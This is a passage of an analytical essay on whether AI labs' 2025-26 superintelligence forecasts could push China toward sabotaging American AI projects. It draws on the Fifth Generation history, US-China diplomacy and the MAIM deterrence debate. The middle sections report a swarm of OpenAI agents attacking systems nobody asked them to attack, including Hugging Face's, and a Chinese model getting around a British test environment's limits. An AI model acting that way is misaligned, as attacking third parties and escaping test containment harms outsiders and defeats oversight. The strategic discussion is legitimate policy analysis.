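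At least some of the worry in Washington was sincere. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, took the Japanese plan seriously, and so did Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computing laboratory at MIT. Dertouzos feared that Japanese companies would bring American ideas to market first, and he wrote to the heads of American computer companies to warn them.

His warnings had some effect. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, gathered 18 industry leaders in Florida to discuss joint research. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies and spent about $300 million over the next eight years. The companies chose which research projects to fund, and their staff worked on them together. This copied some of the cooperation that American executives admired in Japan,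 but without giving the US government control. In 1984 Congress reduced the risk that such joint research would break competition law.

But American industry had begun to organise against Japanese competition before anyone took the Fifth Generation seriously. In 1979 the Pentagon had started a $320 million programme to improve military chips, partly because of Japanese success in the chip market. Japan's AI plan seemed more alarming because Japanese companies had already won so much of the market for memory chips.

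Roland and Shiman think it is futile to guess whether Strategic Computing would have existed without the Japanese plan. They give equal prominence to Kahn's ideas about technology, Reagan's increase in military spending and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. Japan's announcement seems to have affected the timing and funding much more than the research itself. Kahn already wanted to do the research, but he might have waited years for similar funding.

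### The people who explained the threat

Few members of Congress could judge a Japanese plan for logic programming, so they relied on American experts to interpret it. The best known was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had visited Japan. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to take over AI as it had taken over other American inventions.

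*The fifth generation* (Creative Computing, 1984) presents the contest as a matter of national power as well as sales. It opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war, and mentions that Japanese naval officers memorised his treatise in the Second World War. This opening could easily make a reader forget that Japan was by then an American ally and that the project belonged to its trade ministry.

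Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could respond to Japan. DARPA had funded his research for years. He had also helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two companies that later won contracts under Strategic Computing. He worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and the Japanese plan implied that his field was about to become very important.

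These interests gave Feigenbaum and other researchers a reason to repeat the most alarming interpretation of the Japanese plan, but they do not show that he was insincere. He knew the subject well, and a scientist who believes in a technology will usually have built a career on it. Roland and Shiman write that other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little" while Congress treated him as a prophet. The new programme added to existing research budgets without taking money from anyone, so even the scientists who doubted him stood to gain and had little reason to tell Congress that it was worrying too much.

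Some experts objected, but too late to affect the decision. In December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money, a panel of Pentagon advisers endorsed the military uses of the new computers. Two members dissented in part. One of them, Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computers, warned against "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. The panel had not been asked to study the competition with Japan.

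Japan's manufacturing record probably did as much as any book to persuade Congress. Battista told Cooper to look at what the Japanese had done to the American car industry. That record proved Japanese companies could manufacture well, but it was little evidence that they could make a machine reason. Americans had similarly read too much into Sputnik.

The fear of being outspent turned out to be mistaken. Strategic Computing cost just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, about 2.4 times as much as the whole Fifth Generation project.

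### Britain and the European Community

A British government delegation attended the Tokyo conference, and Japan invited Britain to take part in the project. In 1982 a committee under John Alvey, an engineer at British Telecom, recommended a national programme instead. The government approved it the following year with a budget of £350 million, of which £200 million was public money. The Alvey programme ran from 1984 to 1990 and paid for work on chips, software and "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

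Britain reacted more directly to Japan than the United States did, but British AI researchers had also lost funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing report on AI, and the government then ended its support for the subject at most universities. Like Kahn's colleagues in the United States, British researchers could use the Japanese plan to win that money back.

The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984. Its first phase had a budget of 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro), half from the Community and half from the participants. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, had started bringing Europe's large electronics companies together before the Tokyo conference because they were losing ground to American and Japanese competitors. The Fifth Generation project made his case more urgent but was not the original reason for the programme.

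| Programme | Start | Money | Japan's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | Helped to sell research that Kahn already wanted |
| MCC, United States | 1983 | About $300 million over eight years | Alarm about the plan helped bring the companies together |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984 | £350 million planned | The main stimulus, though researchers also wanted to reverse earlier cuts |
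| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU planned for the first phase | Added urgency to talks that were already under way |

The American programme did not produce human-like machines either. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and in the late 1980s it shifted its focus to faster computers for scientific work. But the navy got two usable planning systems, speech recognition research met or exceeded its goals, and a program for scheduling military transport proved valuable in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, and they credit this partly to other programmes and private companies. Japan's choice of technology may have made the lead easier to keep.

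### Why governments only competed

Japan was an American ally and depended on the United States for its defence, so a Japanese lead in AI would not have made American leaders fear for their country's safety. If the Fifth Generation had succeeded, American companies would have lost sales, but they could have bought the machines, licensed the designs or copied the approach. L in the earlier calculation was therefore small. MITI had also presented its plan publicly and sought foreign partners, which left little for spies to discover.

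Competing was also cheap. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, less than a thousandth of the American defence budget of 1981. The money was likely to buy something useful even if the Japanese project failed, whereas sabotaging a project that would have failed anyway achieves nothing. An official who thinks a research programme is worth its cost regardless of what a rival does need not believe the rival's forecast. This helps explain how Cooper could use the Japanese plan so freely while doubting it. It also suggests that a forecast is most likely to provoke a rival programme. China's 2017 AI plan, which followed the victories of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, may be an example.

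The United States was willing to take some harsher measures against Japan despite their alliance. In 1987, during a dispute over memory chips, Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods to punish Japan for breaking a trade agreement. Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in the memory chip market. The United States took no such step over the Fifth Generation, whose results were still only promised.

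China would find competing with American AI labs much more expensive. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power alone are hundreds of times the cost of Strategic Computing, and American export limits make it harder for Chinese labs to buy the best chips. China is also a military rival of the United States, so it could fear much more than lost sales if an American company reached superintelligence first. If Chinese leaders believed that this was about to happen and that their own labs could not catch up, they would have a reason to consider sabotage that no Western government had in 1981.

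## AI company claims in 2025 and 2026 and Beijing's response

Between January 2025 and September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all wrote that superintelligence, or something close to it, was near. Chinese officials and state media rarely responded directly to these forecasts. They objected when American companies asked Washington to hold China back, and the minister of state security warned about existing American models. Beijing's complaints about chips or hacking do not show that it believes the dates the companies forecast.

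### What the companies said

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", but he did not say when it would arrive. In March, Anthropic gave the White House a forecast that included dates. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on 30 July that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive.

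Altman wanted superintelligence to be cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal version. Neither presented it as a way to gain an advantage over China. A Chinese official might have found this mildly reassuring, but neither company had made a binding commitment. Gorbachev distrusted Reagan's offer to share missile defences for a similar reason.

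Amodei was more specific about AI's capabilities in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay. He described AI that would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further off. He also wrote that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", yet saw a "strong chance" that it would come very soon, so a reader in Beijing could cite the essay as evidence either that this AI was imminent or that its timing was uncertain.

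Anthropic hedged less four months later in *2028* (2026), which it released on 14 May while President Trump was visiting Beijing. The paper describes two versions of 2028, the year "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from copying its models, and democracies lead. In the other, China catches up or overtakes. Anthropic thought prompt action might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which it wanted partly so that democracies could "achieve favorable terms with authoritarian states".

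In Fearon's account, a declining state fears exactly those terms. Anthropic also predicted that China would struggle to compete. It cited an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A Chinese official who accepted these figures would have to doubt that building a rival programme, the safest countermeasure, would work.

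Anthropic softened the message in places. It rejected the idea of a race with a finish line, hoped for peaceful relations with China and supported talks between the two countries' safety experts. It described the current American lead only as "at least several months". But it also thought the safety talks would go best if the United States had a large lead, which a Chinese reader could easily take as a demand that China negotiate from weakness.

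In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, added that the labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

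The 1,171 signatures made short AGI timelines harder to dismiss as a sales pitch by a few chief executives, although the signatories did not endorse a date. The signatories work at a handful of companies and influence one another, so their support is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, openly spoke of AGI's arrival. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. On 6 September the company announced it had built an "automated research intern". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same day that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

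Two days later OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof was an index in Jervis's sense, because Chinese mathematicians could check it without trusting OpenAI. It also showed them that OpenAI had a better model than the one it was selling.

| Date | Who | When | How powerful | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
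| January 2025 | Altman | No date | AGI | Discovery and prosperity |
| June 2025 | Altman | "Close" | Superintelligence | Wide access, with no country in control |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | "In sight" | Superintelligence | Personal use by everyone |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Perhaps one to two years | Beyond Nobel winners, in millions of copies | Great benefits, if people manage the risks |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | By 2028 | Enough to alter the balance of power | Better terms with authoritarian states |
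| Early September 2026 | OpenAI | Arriving now | Most economically valuable work | Science and professional work |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Six to twelve months | AI agents able to take over the internet | A warning, which also asked for a continued lead over China |

Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives a rival the most reason to worry, because it combines a date, a large shift in power and a purpose directed at China. In September, OpenAI made bolder claims about timing but said less about what the United States would do to others.

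### The exchange of September 2026

The excitement over Astra did not cause the US-China talks on AI, because the two governments had begun to arrange them well before September. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that China announced an AI dialogue after Trump's May visit but gave no date, and that the United States at first issued no similar statement. By July, officials were planning a meeting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. One consultant expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

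On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Many foreign governments would take this more seriously than a similar remark from a company, since a cabinet member was endorsing the idea that AI would decide the contest between the United States and China.

That week three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies used the method, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

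On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, if it misbehaved in the same way, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

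Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading lab, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators. In the same essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

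Amodei's deadline was for a dangerous accident, not for AGI or an American victory. The accident could harm Chinese computers as much as American ones, so a Chinese official who believed the warning would have reason to want all such projects to slow down. But the official would also read that he wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead.

News reports made the warning sound firmer. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press article, says that Amodei "predicted" that agents could take over the internet in that time unless researchers slowed down. Amodei had called this a worry, and he was referring to agents as misaligned as those in July. Khrushchev's claim of "serial" production had similarly become "mass production" by the time it appeared in an American intelligence estimate.

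On Sunday 13 September, the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" and "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The same day, Trump played down calls to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also published an article that day in a government outlet on the dangers of AI.

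According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, Chen warned in his article that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for much stronger AI security. A minister's article probably takes more than a day to prepare, so Chen is unlikely to have been answering Amodei.

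The foreign ministry replied to Amodei on Monday. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. In the passages the Associated Press quotes, neither Guo nor the Global Times said whether AI agents might take over the internet within a year.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute looked at Amodei's proposal from Beijing's side and asked what the cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it the best chips.

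### The summit and the two official texts

Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI again before the summit, as part of wider trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September and met Trump on the 24th.

The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the United States and China had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would meet again by November. The two countries had also agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main sentences of the announcement.

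China's cabinet, the State Council, published a matching text the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the American one. The Chinese text describes the same dialogue and channel but uses "AI" wherever the White House text uses "SI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses "AI", although the White House had said the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

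Trump had adopted the term "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. White House documents therefore use it to mean AI in general, including existing chatbots. An analyst in Beijing who took the term literally would think the American government believed superintelligence had arrived. Officials who have learned to ignore the term may also miss a document that is actually about machines far beyond human ability.

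The incident channel could be useful if something like the July attack reached China. If escaped American AI agents shut down part of a Chinese power grid, Beijing might suspect an attack by the US government and retaliate. Washington could use the channel to explain that the agents had escaped, but a guilty government would say the same, so the Americans would need to hand over logs or other evidence that Chinese engineers could test. The channel also doesn't address the commitment problem, because it deals with accidents and not with what a stronger United States might later demand.

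*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) calls the summit short on breakthroughs and notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that the technology must develop under human control. Berkowitz (2026) also described continuing friction over AI in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to continue talks between the two governments (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Beijing Review, 2026).

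### The White House Accord and Amodei's sequel

The same day, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also issued an executive order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

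The Accord gives Beijing little reason to expect slower American progress. It is voluntary, so the companies can leave it, and Chinese officials cannot check an audit inside an American lab. Trump then turned down calls to work with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit, The Star reported on 2 October (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Amodei was more positive about what had followed his essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) praised the White House for the incident channel and said the Accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. Anthropic had begun working with its own evaluators. Amodei now wanted a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators at the leading labs. The law would also set "speed limits" to stop AI from building better AI without any human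 involvement.

A speed limit could ease Beijing's fears, because Powell's model implies that a slower shift in power leaves more time to bargain. But Amodei still opposed a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted to keep the chip controls. If the United States slowed down while the controls also slowed China, China would have more time but might be no closer to catching up.

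### Forecasts, chips, copying and hacking

Chinese officials would have objected to much of what American companies and agencies did in 2026 even if they had thought AGI was fifty years away. The table separates the causes of their reactions.

| What China was responding to | Reaction | Would China react this way without expecting AGI soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for chip controls | The Global Times alleged containment | Yes, because the controls already hurt Chinese companies |
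| Accusations of copying models | The Commerce Ministry denied wrongdoing | Yes, because they could lead to new restrictions |
| Models that find and exploit software flaws | Chen called for stronger defences | Yes, because the models exist |
| Warnings that people could lose control of AI | Xi called for human control, and regulators wrote rules for agents | Partly, since agents have already escaped their limits |
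| Predictions of AGI or superintelligence | At most, Guo's complaint about "fearmongering" | Yes, since Guo was defending China against a critic |

An angry reply to chip controls is poor evidence of what Beijing believes about AGI. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China's leaders expect AGI within a few years. If the leaders would be equally likely to denounce the controls whether or not they expected it, then by Bayes' rule the outsider's estimate should stay at 20 percent after a denunciation.

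Chen's article is better evidence of real concern. He singled out products his own experts could assess, and he asked for better Chinese defences instead of a concession from Washington. Mythos had alarmed Chinese specialists since the spring. A cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. However, Chen's ministry also stands to gain authority and money from a threat to national security, as the US Air Force did from the missile gap.

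He was concerned about present-day hacking. The United States and China already accuse each other of it, and Trump said after the May summit that when he raised the subject, Xi brought up American attacks. A state worried about such attacks will repair its software and perhaps hack in return, whether or not it believes the next American model will be superintelligent.

The American government also treated these models as strategic assets. In June it pressed Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A Chinese official could learn more from this than from an essay by Amodei, because the withdrawal stopped Anthropic from selling its best products and so cost far more than publishing an essay.

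### How seriously Beijing takes AGI

China's best-known response to foreign AI followed a demonstration. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later the State Council published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that Lee's defeat had deeply affected Chinese politicians.

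The match was one of several causes. The government had already included AI in its industrial policy in 2015, and scientists and companies wanted more support. The episode resembles the Western response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, except that China was responding to a machine's performance that millions had watched rather than to a plan.

Chinese policy was slow to take up AGI. In April 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, China's Politburo told officials to pay attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI of the kind behind ChatGPT, so Western readers who translate it as AGI may wrongly conclude that Chinese leaders were aiming for AGI.

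In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a Washington research institute, compares four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

Chinese organisations have different goals for AI, so the common claims that China is racing for AGI or ignoring it are too simple. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that superintelligence was the goal. The government's "AI+" initiative, by contrast, aims to get AI into factories, offices and public services. Anthropic warns that China could gain an advantage by deploying slightly weaker models faster than democracies deploy theirs.

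Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn it into economic growth, military power or influence, which might not always be possible. If Chinese leaders agree, the loss they expect from an American success (L in the earlier calculation) is smaller than the American forecasts imply. Their emphasis on using AI widely is consistent with this view, although a government that wanted AGI would also want an economy that used AI well.

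In September 2024, an AI safety framework prepared under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence might come first. An expert commentary on the regulator's website referred to risks to human survival.

These documents show that officials know the argument for a rapid rise to superintelligence and do not regard it as absurd, but not that they expect one, since regulators are expected to list even unlikely dangers. Anthropic's share filing lists human extinction for a similar reason. The frameworks also describe AI as dangerous whoever builds it, which is a reason for safety rules or a treaty more than for attacks on American labs.

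The rules have become more concrete. In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by AI agents, and said that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese labs have been slower to act. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading labs had published any safety test results. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a British government test environment.

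China's treatment of American chips is the strongest public evidence against the idea that its leaders expect AGI very soon. A government that thought the next two years would decide the balance of power would presumably take every chip it could get. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying AI chips from Nvidia, according to the Financial Times. When Trump visited in May 2026, the two countries were still at an impasse over sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. Chinese AI executives say they are short of computing power, and one called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge".

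Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders who expected AGI soon would discourage such purchases 10 percent of the time, and leaders who did not would do so 40 percent of the time. The outsider's estimate of the probability that China's leaders expect AGI soon would then fall from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But Beijing may have had other motives, such as fear of hidden access to the chips or the wish to make Chinese firms buy from Huawei. If those motives would lead even leaders who expected AGI soon to discourage purchases 30 percent of the time, the estimate would fall only to about 16 percent. The chip decisions were also made before Astra appeared, and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds since.

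Chinese scholars and commentators disagree. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) took a measured view of the May summit, describing a shift towards handling AI more pragmatically as competition intensified. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist whom Xi has publicly praised, warned with Western colleagues in July 2025 that people might lose control of advanced AI.

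Chinese state media and commentators cited in a July 2026 Asia Times report argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. If they meant what they wrote, they did not think an American lab was about to win a decisive advantage. But official media have an obvious reason to tell Chinese readers that their country is winning.

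### What officials may believe in private

Public statements can overstate a government's alarm, as Soviet denunciations of the Strategic Defense Initiative did. The evidence of the Soviet exaggeration came from a party official's papers, and comparable Chinese papers will probably stay secret for decades.

Governments can also be more alarmed than their public statements suggest. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company would have superintelligence by 2028, saying so might frighten their own investors, encourage Washington to tighten its controls and reveal how far behind they thought they were. They might prefer to talk about cooperation while they prepared. Guo's reply of 14 September is consistent with both this fear and a belief that Amodei was exaggerating.

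There is also no single Chinese view. The foreign ministry wants to look responsible to other countries, the internet regulator writes rules, and the Ministry of State Security looks for enemies. Each may read the same forecast differently, as Yarhi-Milo would expect. The Ministry of State Security matters most for sabotage because it runs much of China's foreign spying and its minister is the official who named American models as a danger.

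China's actions would be harder to fake than its statements. A sudden rush to buy any available chips, or an offer to give up something valuable in return for limits on American training runs, would suggest that its leaders believed the short timelines. None of the Chinese officials quoted here threatened an American lab, but that is only weak evidence that no one in Beijing has considered sabotage, because a government that hoped to deny an attack would not announce it beforehand.

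## Proposals and preparations to attack AI projects

In March 2025 three American writers argued that great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In August 2026 a Washington research institute advised the US government to rehearse an intervention to stop China from building AGI. Several analysts at RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, think a war over AGI is unlikely, but their reasons depend heavily on what leaders believe.

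### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to labs, and later became Meta's AI chief. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

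The paper begins with a state that is losing the race to superintelligence. The leader might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for instance by locating all of its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. The paper distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could cripple its rival's infrastructure but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons.

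A state that expects to lose everything to a rival's AI project has good reason to sabotage it first. It could covertly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, attack data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such sabotage is fairly easy, so they expect any bid for dominance to provoke it. A government that foresees this should not make the bid. They write that this standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), "already describes the strategic picture". To make it more stable, they suggest that governments tell each other which acts would bring which responses, build AI infrastructure far from cities, and let rivals see into their data centres.

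The claim that states will be tempted to sabotage AI projects is more plausible than the claim that the threat of sabotage will deter anyone. A government that ignores a nuclear threat may lose its cities, but one that ignores a MAIM threat may lose only a project or a few months of work, so it might decide to go ahead and repair the damage. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state carrying out a MAIM threat would have to strike first, in peacetime, based on intelligence about a computer program.

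A Chinese official looking for a bid for dominance could use labs' forecasts to decide which project to watch and how much time was left, even though a forecast is not itself such a bid. *Superintelligence Strategy* could also influence that official. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A leader who accepted that comparison would expect a far greater loss (L in the earlier calculation) than one who had read only Altman's or Zuckerberg's essays.

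### What a rival would have to see

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal in a RAND publication, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restated their main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He does not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

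The objection about hundreds of targets is strong against a plan to destroy a whole industry but weaker against MAIM's milder forms, since a saboteur might try to spoil only the most advanced project.

Observing progress is a problem for every form of MAIM. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that the important advances are in data, private code and company computers, which outsiders cannot count as they count missiles. Miles Brundage is more hopeful in another chapter. The most advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and large data centres need a great deal of money and power, so inspectors could estimate how much computing a country has and then ask its labs to account for how they used it. But he accepts that outward signs alone are unlikely to show whether a data centre is doing military or civilian work.

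Inspectors could learn more inside the data centres, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in their chapter that governments would resist because an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival could also expose a lab's algorithms and its country's military weaknesses. The transparency that MAIM needs would therefore help a rival copy a project and perhaps sabotage it.

China may be able to monitor American AI labs without permission. Brundage cites RAND research which found that the leading companies were years away from reliably protecting themselves against sophisticated state hackers. If so, China may know more about the labs than MAIM's critics assume. Poor security makes a MAIM threat easier to carry out, but it also lets China steal the work instead of destroying it.

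Even with good intelligence, a government would have to decide what it will not tolerate. Suppose Beijing warned that it would sabotage any lab that automated AI research. Labs are automating this work gradually, as OpenAI's "automated research intern" shows. They would already have crossed a red line set at partial automation, and by the time they crossed one set at full automation, it might be too late for sabotage to help.

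Mueller notes that a precise red line makes a threat more credible but also lets the opponent know how far it can safely go. A vague one may keep a cautious opponent further from the line. This partly answers Mazarr, since deterrence can work without an exact threshold. But vague warnings work best on governments that are listening for them, and an American company could cross a line that Beijing had described only to Washington.

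Without a visible threshold, an official may rely on dates. If a lab says it will have superintelligence in 2028, the official can plan around that year, however poor the evidence for it. Forecasts could then affect when a state acts even if they do little to persuade it that action is necessary.

### Recovery after an attack

Sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it. A lab can keep copies of its models in several places, and its researchers remember what they have learned, but destroyed chips are harder to replace.

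China would gain less from sabotaging the leading American lab if other American labs were close behind it. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead of China, a second American lab is one month behind the leader, and sabotage delays the leader by four months. The American lead would shrink only to five months, because the second lab would then be ahead. Without a close second lab, the lead would shrink to two months, which Beijing might think well worth the risk. To get a similar result against several closely matched labs, China would have to disrupt them at about the same time, and each additional operation would make discovery more likely.

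If its sabotage were discovered, China could also face a stronger opponent. Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role in managing the dangers of AI if China starts sabotaging American projects. The American programme might then become better protected and more closely tied to the armed forces.

These are good reasons to expect sabotage to fail, but Mueller observes that a state has little incentive to hold back from an attack that risks little, even if the odds are poor. In the earlier illustration, covert sabotage was worthwhile when b was above 0.12. An attack that works only one time in twenty has the same threshold if the attacker loses 0.6 by attacking instead of 3.6. A forecast is therefore most likely to encourage minor, deniable interference.

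Mueller doubts that a threat to retaliate in kind would do much to deter an attack, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice some of its own AI industry to damage a more valuable American one.

RAND's analysts prefer to make attacks less useful. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that progress does not depend on a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a broader plan to make the AI industry resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is for the United States to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

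This advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only if rivals can damage each other's projects. Mueller says a country cannot maximise both protection, to deter attacks, and vulnerability, to reassure its rival. He adds that it would be hard to make American AI vulnerable on purpose, because it is so large and belongs to many private firms. Those firms may also not want to pay for the spare capacity that would protect it. If they did, Chinese officials could fully believe an American forecast and still see no point in sabotage.

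### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for what would push a state towards preventive war over AGI and applied it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The table's last column is an estimate of how much a lab's forecast could change each variable.

| Variable | How it applies to AGI | Likely effect of a timeline claim |
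|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever is first. It falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies. | Large, because the claim describes the size and date of the shift |
| How well an attack would work | An attack achieves more if AGI depends on a few huge data centres, and less if developers have spare sites. | Small |
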